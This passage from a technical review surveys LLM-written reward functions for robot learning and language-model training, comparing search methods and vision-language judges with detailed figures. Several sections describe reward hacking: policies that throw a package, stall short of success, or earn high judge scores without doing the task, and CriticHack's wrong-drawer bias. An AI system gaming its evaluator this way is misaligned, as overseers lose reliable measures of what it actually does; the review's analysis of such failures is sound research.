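The filter can still confuse a term with its opposite. The expressions `-0.5 * distance_to_handle` and `+0.5 * distance_to_handle` differ in one character out of 25, so they are 96% similar by a simple count of edits. But the first rewards the gripper for moving toward the handle, and the second rewards it for moving away. Tuning could correct a wrong sign only if it allows negative weights.

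URDP keeps unusual components because they may be good ideas that the other drafts missed. On a task with a simulated five-fingered hand, removing the components that scored above 0.9 from a finished reward made the trained policies worse. According to the paper's text, functions with high uncertainty also get more rounds of tuning. The pseudocode probably contains a mistake, because it divides the number of rounds by the uncertainty, which would give these functions fewer rounds.

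#### Tuning the weights

The numerical search is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far, then uses the model to predict a score and a margin of error for every untried setting. It next tries the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best result. This method suits problems like this one, in which each test takes a lot of computation.

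URDP multiplies the expected improvement by

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j U(r_j)\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^{*})^2\Big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight of component $j$ and $\theta_j^{*}$ is its weight in the best setting so far. Moving the weight of `reach` by 1 reduces the expected improvement by 22%, while moving the weight of the rare term by 1 reduces it by 61%. The search therefore changes the weights of familiar terms more freely. That seems backwards, since nobody knows much about the right weight for an unusual term, but the method worked well in practice. Across the Isaac Gym tasks, it did as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation or better with 80% of the training runs.

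#### The savings

The table shows the average number of training runs per task.

| Benchmark | Eureka | URDP | URDP as share of Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (9 tasks) | 68.7 | 39.5 | 58% |
| Bi-DexHands (20 tasks) | 80.1 | 57.8 | 72% |
| ManiSkill2 (6 tasks) | 98.7 | 32.3 | 33% |

The paper's overall figure of 52.4% counts the three benchmarks equally. Counting the 35 tasks equally gives 61%. URDP also made about half as many calls to the language model. It saved about 114 hours of computing per task on ManiSkill2, if the runs took as long as those that Sun and colleagues timed.

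When both methods could use the same number of training runs, URDP's rewards led to a success rate of 0.675 on Bi-DexHands, compared with 0.466 for Eureka. On ManiSkill2 the rates were 0.792 and 0.449. On Isaac Gym the average normalised scores were 3.42 and 1.61, an improvement of 113%, although the paper's text gives 132%. An average above 3 is possible only without Ma and colleagues' cap, so the cabinet task may account for much of this gain.

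*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) uses a similar score but treats unusual components as a problem. If a component has no close match, the language model writes alternatives and the system keeps the most consistent one. URDP's result with the five-fingered hand suggests this could remove useful ideas, though it comes from only one task.

Mo's system also tunes each component separately, with its own measure of success, before combining them. This simplifies the search, but components often depend on each other. For instance, tuning `reach` or `opening` alone can't determine the right ratio between their weights. Mo reports that the system performed better and required less evaluation on the Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands tasks.

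### Giving promising candidates more training

Some reward functions look hopeless long before a training run ends. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of which one to train with next as a *bandit problem*, a name that comes from slot machines. A gambler with several machines has to try each one to learn what it pays, but loses every coin spent on a bad one. Here the machines are reward functions, and each play is a short period of training.

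ORSO (Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization) starts a separate policy for each reward function. At each step, it picks one policy, trains it for a hundredth of a full run and measures its score on the task metric. Because a policy improves as it trains, its early scores can be misleading.

The researchers compared several rules for picking the next policy. The best on average was D³RB (Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing), which works like this:

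1. Each candidate has a coefficient $\hat d$, an estimate of how far its scores fall short. All candidates start with the same value.
2. The next turn goes to the candidate with the lowest $\hat d\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of turns it has had. At first, the candidates simply take turns.
3. After each turn, the algorithm compares the candidate's average score with the best average so far, allowing for chance and for the normal cost of learning.
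4. If the candidate is still clearly behind, its $\hat d$ doubles.

A candidate whose coefficient has doubled once gets about a quarter as many turns as one whose coefficient hasn't doubled. After two doublings it gets about a sixteenth as many, but no candidate is ruled out completely.

#### What the guarantee covers

A candidate's *regret* is the gap between its score and the best possible score, summed over its turns. With probability $1-\delta$, the regret of every candidate $i$ is at most

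$$6\,d_*\sqrt{n_*+1}+5c\sqrt{(n_*+1)\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n_*$ is the number of turns the best candidate has had, $d_*$ is its true regret coefficient, $K$ is the number of candidates, $T$ is the total number of turns and $c$ is a constant. The first term is about six times the best candidate's own regret, and the second allows for chance. If a bad candidate falls short by the same amount at every turn, the limit on its turns grows roughly with the square root of $n_*$, so the limit is only about ten times as high when the best candidate has had 100 times as many turns.

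The proof assumes that one candidate's total score is at least as high as any other's whenever the two have had the same number of turns. Zhang and colleagues say that the guarantee still holds if the best candidate starts slowly, but under their assumption all the others have to start at least as slowly. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a candidate that falls behind early and wins later.

#### The measured speed-up

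The researchers tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks, with budgets of 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO achieved a task reward 56% higher than equal allocation did. Based on how long one training update takes, the researchers estimated that ORSO on one graphics processor reached the level of the human-written rewards about as fast as equal allocation did on up to eight.

Part of the advantage may come from better candidate programs. ORSO first tries each program with a random policy and replaces any that crash or return infinite values. In a printed example of equal allocation without this check, many of the first programs were invalid.

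A separate experiment avoids this problem by giving every selection rule the same 96 rewards for a four-legged robot, with a budget of 15 full training runs. D³RB did better than giving all the rewards equal turns. This is unsurprising, since equal turns would give each reward only 16% of a full run.

### When the slow starter would have won

Suppose a search with eight candidates uses a simpler rule. It trains all eight for 10% of a run and keeps the best four. It trains those to 20% and keeps the best two, then trains those to 40% and finishes only the better one. The table gives the success rates each policy would reach if training continued.

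| Candidate | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| G | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search keeps A, B, C and D, then A and B, and finally B, which reaches 0.70. It uses 2.2 full runs instead of eight, but it drops F at the first cut, and F would have reached 0.90.

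If the search trained all eight rewards to 40% of a full run and then finished only the best four, it would keep F and find the best reward. This would take 5.6 full runs, so the saving would fall from 72% to 30%.

ORSO might not find F, although it wouldn't drop it outright. If F's coefficient doubled once and B's didn't, F would have completed only about 25% of its training when B finished. At that point ORSO generates a new set of rewards and resets all the policies. Its test also compares averages over all turns so far, which puts rewards that start slowly at a disadvantage. Linear interpolation between the points in the table gives an average over a full run of 0.43 for F and 0.52 for B, even though F ends well ahead.

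How often this happens depends on the task. A reward with several stages may start slowly because its later terms contribute nothing until the robot has mastered the earlier ones. In their study of the rotating hand, Field and colleagues compared candidates after only 2% of full training, so they could easily have missed a reward of this kind.

### Continuing from an earlier policy

In Eureka, every new policy has to learn the basics again, such as how to stand or how to reach the handle. Huang, Chang and colleagues, in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, avoid much of this repetition. Their system, ROSKA, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. After the first round, it works as follows:

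1. GPT-4o writes six new reward functions, using the best one so far as a starting point.
2. For each reward, ROSKA mixes the best policy so far with an untrained one:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}.$$

3. It tests 12 values of $\alpha$, the share of the old policy, by training each mixture for just 200 updates. Six values are fixed in advance, and Bayesian optimisation chooses the others.
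4. It trains the most promising mixture in full with the new reward.
5. If no policy beats the previous best, GPT-4o writes six more rewards. Otherwise, the best policy and its reward go on to the next round.

The random part is there because a fully trained network can lose its ability to learn something new. Keeping the whole old policy scored 6.24 on the humanoid task, with a standard deviation of 3.76, which was lower than Eureka's 7.24. On one of the robot-hand tasks it scored 21.58, higher than Eureka's 9.56. With the searched values of $\alpha$, ROSKA scored 9.10 on the humanoid task and 24.34 on the robot-hand task.

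The next table shows how the results depend on the amount of simulated experience, given as a percentage of Eureka's total from five rounds of six rewards.

| Method | Experience used | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 100% | 10.2 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| ROSKA | 56% | 10.7 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| ROSKA | 74% | 10.9 | 7.1 | 14.4 |
| ROSKA | 89% | 12.0 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

ROSKA matched or beat Eureka with 44% less experience. With 11% less, it did better on all six tasks in the main comparison. In the text, Huang and colleagues also credit ROSKA with improvements of 84% and 184% on two other hand tasks, but those figures belong to a variant that tests evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and uses about 2.5 times as much experience. ROSKA itself improved by 59% and 161%.

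It's also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from reusing the policy. The paper includes a version that always starts from a random policy, but its scores are identical to Eureka's, down to the standard deviations. The two should still differ, because that version requests more rewards after a failed round, so the researchers may have reused Eureka's results.

### Sharing experience between rewards

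A policy that isn't useful can still produce useful experience. When a robot moves its gripper, the simulator computes the same next state whatever the reward function is. Only the reward for that step changes, and the new reward code can recompute it.

*LaRes* (2025) uses this to train several policies from one store of experience:

1. A language model writes a population of reward functions, which guide the training of the policies.
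2. All the policies add their experience to a shared buffer. Each stored step carries one reward from every function.
3. The system evaluates the policies, and the language model improves the reward functions.
4. The new functions relabel the old steps, and training continues.

The system uses *Thompson sampling* to decide which policies should gather more experience. It randomly draws a plausible value for each policy and picks the policy with the highest one, so it often chooses policies that look good and some that have had little testing. The system also rescales rewards and constrains the policies' parameters to stop a policy from collapsing when its reward changes.

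If eight policies have each taken 100,000 steps in the simulator, a new reward function can start with 800,000 labelled steps without any new simulation. *LaRes* reports better sample efficiency and final performance than strong baselines.

Relabelling suits SAC but not PPO, which discards old experience. As with CARD's stored trajectories, the buffer also has to contain every value the reward function uses. If no earlier policy moved the drawer, `opening` will be zero at every stored step, however good the new reward is.

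### Scores that depend on a policy's history

When policies share training, their scores depend on more than their current rewards. Suppose the first reward in a search teaches a robot to reach the handle, and the second contains only the `opening` term. A policy that continues from the first round already reaches the handle and soon learns to pull, so the second reward appears to work well, even though a new policy trained with it alone may never touch the drawer.

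Shared experience can hide the same weakness. With the second reward, a policy could learn from recordings in which other policies had already opened the drawer. Its score would show that the reward can identify good behaviour, but not that the reward can guide an untrained robot to discover that behaviour.

Continued training also raises scores by itself. By the fifth round, a ROSKA policy can build on five periods of training, while each Eureka policy has had only one. A new reward could therefore produce a new best score without being better than the old one. To check for this, a search could continue training with the old reward for the same number of steps and accept the new reward only if it produces a higher score.

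The problem is harder to resolve when the reward changes during a run. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten candidates and reviews them at regular checkpoints, the first after 1% of training. At each checkpoint, a model can keep a candidate, abandon it or rewrite its reward code, for instance by adding a bonus for exploration. Training then continues with the new code. The final program may work only because of what the policy learned from an earlier version.

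None of this matters much to someone who only needs a working policy. Huang and colleagues deliberately look for rewards that improve an existing policy, and argue that requiring one reward for all of training makes the search harder than necessary. But someone who wants to reuse the reward code with a different robot or learning algorithm, or compare it with an expert's reward, should either train a new policy with the final code or keep the whole sequence of rewards as a curriculum.

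ORSO avoids most of these problems because each policy trains with only one reward and starts afresh whenever the set of rewards changes. To check its choices, Zhang and colleagues trained new policies with each of the 96 rewards for the four-legged robot, using five random seeds per reward. The best reward scored 10.24, the worst scored zero and the median was about 5.2. Across repeated searches, ORSO had picked the rewards that ranked first, fifth and eighth, all within 7% of the best score, so stopping early did little harm, at least on this task.

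Huang and colleagues' scores are for policies produced by the whole sequence, so they don't show how well ROSKA's final rewards would train a new policy. Testing this with five new runs would bring ROSKA's total experience to the equivalent of about 32 full Eureka runs, including about 27 for its search. Eureka uses 35 runs, 30 for its search and five for its final test, so ROSKA would still use about 9% less experience, or 38% less at its smallest setting.

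## Replacing the human judge of the finished behaviour

A search that needs fewer training runs still has to score the policies it trains, usually with the task metric. For running and jumping, people found faults that the metric missed, but only by watching the robot. Since late 2025, several systems have used language models instead of people to judge the finished behaviour.

### A package that arrives the wrong way

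*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanoidBench. A simulated humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it gently to a target about two metres away. The benchmark counts an attempt as a success if the package comes within 10 centimetres of the target, measured horizontally. It doesn't check how the package got there, so a robot trained with one of Eureka's rewards could succeed by throwing it.

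Task success and agreement with the instruction are therefore separate measures. Lee and colleagues restate the reward design problem to aim at the second:

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}\;S\big(A(R),\,I\big).$$

As before, $A(R)$ is the policy that training produces. $I$ is the instruction, and $S$ scores how well the policy's behaviour matches it.

The numbers in Eureka's training summary can be nearly the same for a push and a throw. For example, in one program GPT-5 wrote for this task, the speed term stops rising at 0.6 metres per second, so the term has the same value for a package sliding at that speed and one flying at 3 metres per second.

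GPT-5 also gave the program a term for hand contact, which would reveal a throw. But a summary can reveal a fault only if some logged quantity measures it, and the model has to choose that quantity before anyone has seen the robot misbehave.

### LEARN-Opt: metrics written from a description

LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (November 2025), has a language model write the task metric as well as the reward. It works from a text description of the robot and the goal, without the simulator's source code:

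1. The model writes eight reward functions, and the system trains a policy with each.
2. The model plans how to measure good performance and turns the plan into two short programs. One computes a metric from the recorded states and actions, and the other ranks the policies by it.
3. The system repeats the second step to get three such analysers, which vote on the best policy.
4. The model revises the winning reward function, and the same three analysers judge every later round.

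Each search has five rounds of eight candidates, which takes 40 training runs. The researchers ran ten searches for each of five tasks, or 400 runs per task, and gave Eureka the same number of runs. They then tested the final rewards with new random seeds, using metrics they had written themselves.

| Task and measure | Benchmark's reward | Eureka, average (best) | LEARN-Opt, average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
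| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 (7.82) | 5.30 (8.07) |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 (5.90) | 4.46 (5.42) |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.52) |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.39) |
| Pole on a cart, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 (4.52) | 5.59 (3.40) |

The best of LEARN-Opt's ten searches beat the benchmark's reward on four of the five tasks, but the average search did worse than that reward on all five, as did Eureka's average search.

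The researchers used their own metrics to find the best of the ten finalists. Someone without such metrics would have to let the analysers choose, and the experiment doesn't show how well they would choose. A single search would be more likely to give an average result.

The model-written metrics also seem to worsen results on some tasks. When the researchers supplied their own metrics during the search, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Results for the humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and those for the pole got slightly worse.

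All five tasks have goals that are easy to measure, such as running forward as fast as possible. A gentle push is harder to measure. The model could write a metric for hand contact if the description lists the positions of the hands and the package, but it would again have to foresee the problem, because LEARN-Opt's analysers never watch the robot.

### RDA: a video score for every subtask

The Reward Design Agent (RDA), which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a vision-language model that does look at the robot. GPT-5 fills every role in the search:

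1. It divides the instruction into subtasks, seven for the package, and writes several reward programs with components for them.
2. The system trains a policy with each program and records three attempts.
3. GPT-5 looks at images from each attempt, along with the reward code and the values of its components. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
4. The program with the highest average score goes on to the next round. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and it revises the code to fix the faults it found.

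Each search has five rounds. A tabletop task from ManiSkill uses four candidates per round, for a total of 20 training runs and 20 to 40 GPU hours. A HumanoidBench task uses eight, for a total of 40 runs and 240 to 360 GPU hours.

In one round of the package task, the robot pushed the box by leaning its upper body on it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both palms. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. After that, the robot earned little reward for pushing unless both hands were on the box.

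In this attempt, the box stopped close to the target and stayed there for almost 200 steps without registering as a success. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement, but the reward may have been at fault instead. In the first program that Lee and colleagues print, the terms other than success can add up to 1.1 points per step, while success gives 8 points once and ends the episode. With their discount factor of 0.98, even half a point per step is worth about 25 points over a long episode, so the robot would get more reward by stopping just short of the target, as with the drawer held at 95%. The printed program may not be the one GPT-5 analysed, because the component names differ. Still, a model that only describes what the robot did in a video could easily miss a cause like this.

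#### Results

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of the final policies matched the instruction. The table gives these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the success rates.

| Reward | ManiSkill, agreement | ManiSkill, success | HumanoidBench, agreement | HumanoidBench, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
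| Benchmark's dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On short tabletop tasks, video adds little, perhaps because tasks such as putting a peg in a hole can be done in few unusual ways. On the four humanoid tasks, it makes a large difference to agreement but none to success. In the published version, Lee and colleagues say that RDA succeeds less often than Eureka on some tasks and that their main contribution is better agreement.

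On the package task, RDA's policies reached full success within the first two rounds, when their agreement was only 0.30. Agreement rose to 0.68 by the end, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. The success rate alone would have given no reason to continue the search, because it was already at its maximum.

In an ablation on the package task and a task of plugging in a charger, most of the gain came from the video analysis. Eureka had an agreement of 0.31 and a success rate of 0.50. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised these to 0.35 and 0.55, and adding the video analysis raised them to 0.82 and 0.83. Dividing the task into subtasks then raised the success rate to 1.0 but barely changed agreement.

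Video feedback didn't remove the need for many training runs. With one candidate per round instead of eight, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.46 and success from 1.0 to 0.20.

Lee and colleagues write that they divided agreement ratings from 1 to 5 by five. That can't give a score below 0.2, yet they report 0.08 for the benchmark's reward on the package task, so they probably subtracted 1 and divided by 4. If so, RDA's 0.68 on that task corresponds to a rating of 3.7, where 3 means partially correct and 4 means mostly correct.

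### ROOT: a tree of past experiments

RDA carries only the best program into the next round. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, keep every experiment in a tree, much like RF-Agent's, but add a description of what each robot looked like. One round of their system, which dates from October 2026, goes as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the records in three roles. A Proposer suggests which earlier program to revise and how, a Critic looks for weak assumptions and overlooked experiments, and a Strategist settles on a plan.
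2. Claude writes the new program, and the system trains a policy from scratch with it.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the policy from several angles and describes how it differs from the requested behaviour.
4. The tree stores the program, the policy, the measurements, the video critique and a short lesson. It keeps failed experiments too.

At the end, ROOT picks the policy whose description best fits the request. If the simulator's measurements and the video description conflict on whether the robot moved or fell, the prompts tell the Proposer to trust the measurements.

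The paper gives the length of each training run, between 10 million and 98 million simulation steps, but not the number of runs in a search.

#### An outside test of the older methods

ROOT's experiments also test CARD, Eureka, Text2Reward and L2R, none of which ROOT's team developed. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, within each task, the same training settings. The comparison includes LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between trajectories, but omits the hand-written reward that LAPP normally adds.

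All the tasks involve locomotion, while CARD's original tests used robot arms and objects. Three tasks use gaits of a four-legged robot, the Go2, and two use the simulated ant. For these five, the table gives a percentage based mainly on how well the leg movements match the requested pattern. For the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, it gives speed multiplied by the share of the episode that the robot survives. The last row gives the average rating from three vision-language models on a scale from 1 to 5.

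| Task | Eureka | Text2Reward | L2R | CARD | LAPP | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, trot | 79.6 | 78.1 | 9.8 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Go2, pace | 74.9 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 76.1 | 7.5 | 78.4 |
| Go2, canter | 0.8 | 67.8 | 1.4 | 19.1 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Ant, sideways crawl | 1.8 | 65.2 | 32.3 | 1.4 | 31.2 | 47.7 |
| Ant, forward creep | 1.0 | 15.9 | 35.0 | 12.6 | 54.4 | 35.5 |
| Hopper | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.71 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
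| HalfCheetah | 1.79 | 7.08 | 6.50 | 6.75 | 3.42 | 6.99 |
| Average rating | 3.16 | 3.33 | 3.56 | 3.47 | 3.48 | 4.14 |

ROOT comes first or second on every task. CARD matches Eureka on trotting and clearly beats it on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but both fail at crawling sideways. This supports the earlier finding that CARD can perform as well as Eureka while training far fewer policies.

Text2Reward is the oldest and simplest of the systems that write complete reward programs, yet it beats Eureka on six of the seven tasks and CARD on five. One explanation is that a newer language model writes good first drafts, so revisions add less than they did with GPT-4.

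Luck could also explain the result. The paper's margins of error come from testing one chosen policy three times, so they don't measure how much a second search would differ. In LEARN-Opt's ten searches for the ant, the speeds averaged 5.3 with a standard deviation of 2.5, which suggests that a second search could differ a lot.

ROOT's ablation suggests the same. Across the canter and the two ant tasks, the average score fell from 51% to 11% without the history of past experiments, and to 2% without both the history and the video critiques. But the version without both scored about 1% on the sideways crawl and the canter, where Text2Reward scored 65% and 68% with the same language model. Either something else in ROOT holds the reduced version back, or single searches vary so much that the ablation is a poor measure of the size of each effect. The researchers also didn't test a version with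 the history but no video critiques, so it is unknown how much the critiques add to the full system.

#### What the search cost

Each method kept its own number of candidates and its own way of choosing the final policy, so the table doesn't compare methods on equal budgets. Sadikoglu and colleagues examine training compute and model queries on two tasks, the sideways crawl and the canter. ROOT had the highest ratings on both and used less training compute than Eureka. CARD used far less compute than ROOT but had lower ratings. ROOT made more model queries than the four older systems that write reward code, but fewer than LAPP.

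These results show that more training doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Nobody tested CARD with ROOT's budget, so we can't tell whether ROOT uses a given budget better. If CARD takes three programs per search, as in its original experiments, a user could run several searches within the budget of one longer search and keep the best result, but would need a reliable way to tell which was best.

### How independent the judges are

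A model that guides a search shouldn't also grade the result. If GPT-5 did both and mistook a shove for a push, the search would keep programs that produce shoves, and GPT-5 would rate them highly. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings to reduce this risk. It receives only the video and the instruction, not the reward code. But both models come from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 rated each video four times, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time.

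ROOT separates the roles further by using Gemini 3.1 Pro to guide the search and Seed 2.1 Turbo, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.6V to give the final ratings. Of these three raters, only Gemma shares a developer with Gemini.

RDA has another overlap within the search itself. When GPT-5 scores an attempt, it is given the component values that the reward program computed and is prompted to cite them. These values can reveal weak contact that is hard to see in an image. But they come from the program being tested, so if it measures contact wrongly, part of the evidence for the score is wrong too.

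### Agreement with people

Sadikoglu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of videos for the canter and the two ant tasks. Excluding ties, ROOT was preferred in 51% to 63% of the comparisons, depending on the task, and 51% is barely above chance.

The difference was much larger in the vision-language models' ratings. On these three tasks, they rated ROOT 0.7 to 1.5 points above the average of the other methods, on a scale spanning four points. People also rated ROOT higher, but the models' ratings seem to overstate its advantage.

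The ratings also don't match the measurements. LAPP's trot was rated 3.94 but scored 0.0%, and L2R's was rated 4.61, almost the same as ROOT's 4.67, but scored 9.8%. L2R has the highest average rating of the older methods, so it is the baseline for ROOT's reported 16.5% improvement, even though it scored below 15% on all three Go2 gaits.

The models' disagreement with the trotting score may be partly due to how the score is calculated. It multiplies four factors, for survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a single factor near zero brings the whole score near zero. A robot with well-coordinated legs but the wrong speed could look fine to a judge and still score badly. Printing the four factors separately would show which of them caused a low score.

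*OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's judgements directly with human labels on 100 real-robot videos, split evenly between successes and failures. GPT-5 saw 32 frames of each video and agreed with the human label on 78 of them. If GPT-5 misjudges successes and failures equally often, it would mark 22% of videos as successes for a policy that always fails and 78% for one that always succeeds. With enough videos, it could still rank these two policies correctly.

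Special training probably helps models judge robot videos. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to rate computer-generated robot videos, and the model gave the same score as people for 88% of more than 5,000 videos. *RoboWorM* (2026) found that current models without such training struggle with fine details of space and physics.

These averages are reassuring only if the errors are scattered. If the judge overrates one kind of behaviour every time, more videos won't correct the error, and a search may select exactly that behaviour.

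### Behaviour that fools the judge

Some errors are basic. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, on videos of a robot pulling out a drawer. The model gave a failed attempt 5 out of 5 and a successful one 2 out of 5.

Robots can learn to exploit such errors when a model's scores are the reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model often marked a nut-assembly task as complete too early, and a policy trained on its scores never learned the task. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks using only a model's scores. The robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with scores from GPT-5, and on 24 with scores from a model trained for scoring. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, most failures came from policies that earned high scores without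 doing the task.

Schroeder and colleagues found that all the models they tested repeatedly missed brief events, misjudged objects that the camera showed only partly, and gave moderate scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal. Missing brief events is a particular concern for the package task, because a kick may happen between two of the images that the judge receives.

RDA and ROOT should be less vulnerable than systems that train directly on a model's scores. Their policies learn from reward code, and the judge only helps to choose among the finished policies and suggests revisions. Training therefore can't adjust a policy's movements millions of times to raise the judge's score, although the search still favours policies that the judge overrates.

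#### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how such a bias can spread even as the success rate rises. They told a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it further on scores from Robometer, a model that judges robot videos. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it failed the task but opened the drawer above also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward was the simulator's own completion signal, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the share of these wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

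Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because most of the untrained policy's failures were easy to recognise, as the policy had hardly moved anything. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the policy had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. Let $p(c)$ be the frequency of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, let $r$ be the judge's score, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. When training has only just begun to change the policy,

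$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r].$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if success scores higher. Here the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, success 0.64 and all attempts together 0.32.

The same arithmetic affects a search that selects reward programs by a judge's average score. The published figures imply an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Suppose one program trains a policy that opens the correct drawer in 60% of attempts and never opens the wrong one, while another trains a policy that opens the correct drawer in 40% of attempts and the wrong one in another 40%. The first policy would average 0.46 and the second 0.54, so the search would keep the second program, although its policy succeeds less often.

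The problem also appeared on a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8% of attempts before the extra training. This rose to 24% after training with Robometer's scores and to 10% after training with the completion signal.

### What people still need to check

Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. Someone runs the starting policy, sorts the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and has the judge score them. If the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven of these the researchers had made it before training.

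Testing a judge requires between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, which people can label from video if no simulator can do so. At half a minute per attempt, labelling takes between one hour and a little over four, far less than the 23 hours or more that people spent watching videos in each REvolve search. The same labels can be reused to test several judges.

A search for reward code would need to adapt this check, because an untrained robot that falls over at once produces no failures that a judge might mistake for success. People could instead label attempts by first-round policies, when a robot may already be leaning on the package or kicking it. They would need to look for failures that resemble success, since a judge is most likely to overrate those.

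A person should also watch the final policy before anyone uses it, preferably at full frame rate and from more than one angle. Comparing the judge's rating with a measurement can show which behaviours to check first. For example, a trot that the judge rates 4.61 but that scores 9.8% on the measurement is worth checking, because either number could be wrong.

Physical robots need more safeguards than a judge that watches videos. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit errors in their own, more robust judge, and that any deployment needs external safety limits, monitoring and validation. Newer vision-language models will probably make fewer of these errors, but people can confirm this only by continuing to compare the models' judgements with their own.

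## Reward code for training language models

Reward code can also train a language model. The policy is then the language model, an episode is one answer to one question, and the reward program scores the text of the answer. For a mathematics question, the program might compare the final number with the known solution and add points for written working.

Scoring text avoids some of the problems of robot reward code. Reward code can rescore an old answer from the question and answer alone, without restoring a simulator to an earlier state. An answer usually gets a single score at the end, so the model can't collect reward by putting off finishing, as the robot did by holding the drawer at 95%. A language model can usually answer some questions correctly before training, while an untrained robot may never open the drawer.

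The methods below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in a group earns the same bonus, the bonus has no effect.

### The price of a run and of a grade

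Running the reward code takes almost no time. In one training stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), computing the rewards took about 11 seconds of a run of about 2.7 hours.

Training a language model can take far more computation than training a robot. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours for one run with a model of seven or eight billion parameters. The robot tasks that Sun and colleagues timed took between half an hour and about four hours, on a much slower GPU. At 240 GPU-hours or more per run, trying 50 reward functions on the language model would take at least 12,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The same paper found that the early part of a run can predict its final performance well.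 If this also holds when the reward function changes, it could help a search drop weak candidates early.

When no program can check the answers to a question, such as a request for medical advice, a large model usually grades every answer instead. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that grading a thousand answers to health questions costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. At those rates, grading 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma.

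Gemma, the cheap grader, seems good enough for many purposes. Across medical, legal and financial questions, models trained on its grades scored on average only 0.01 lower (out of 1) than those trained with the best grader tested. The researchers didn't train with Opus because of the cost, so they can't rule out that it would have done better. Very weak graders did cause harm, and one small model ended up worse than before training.

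### A search for mathematics rewards

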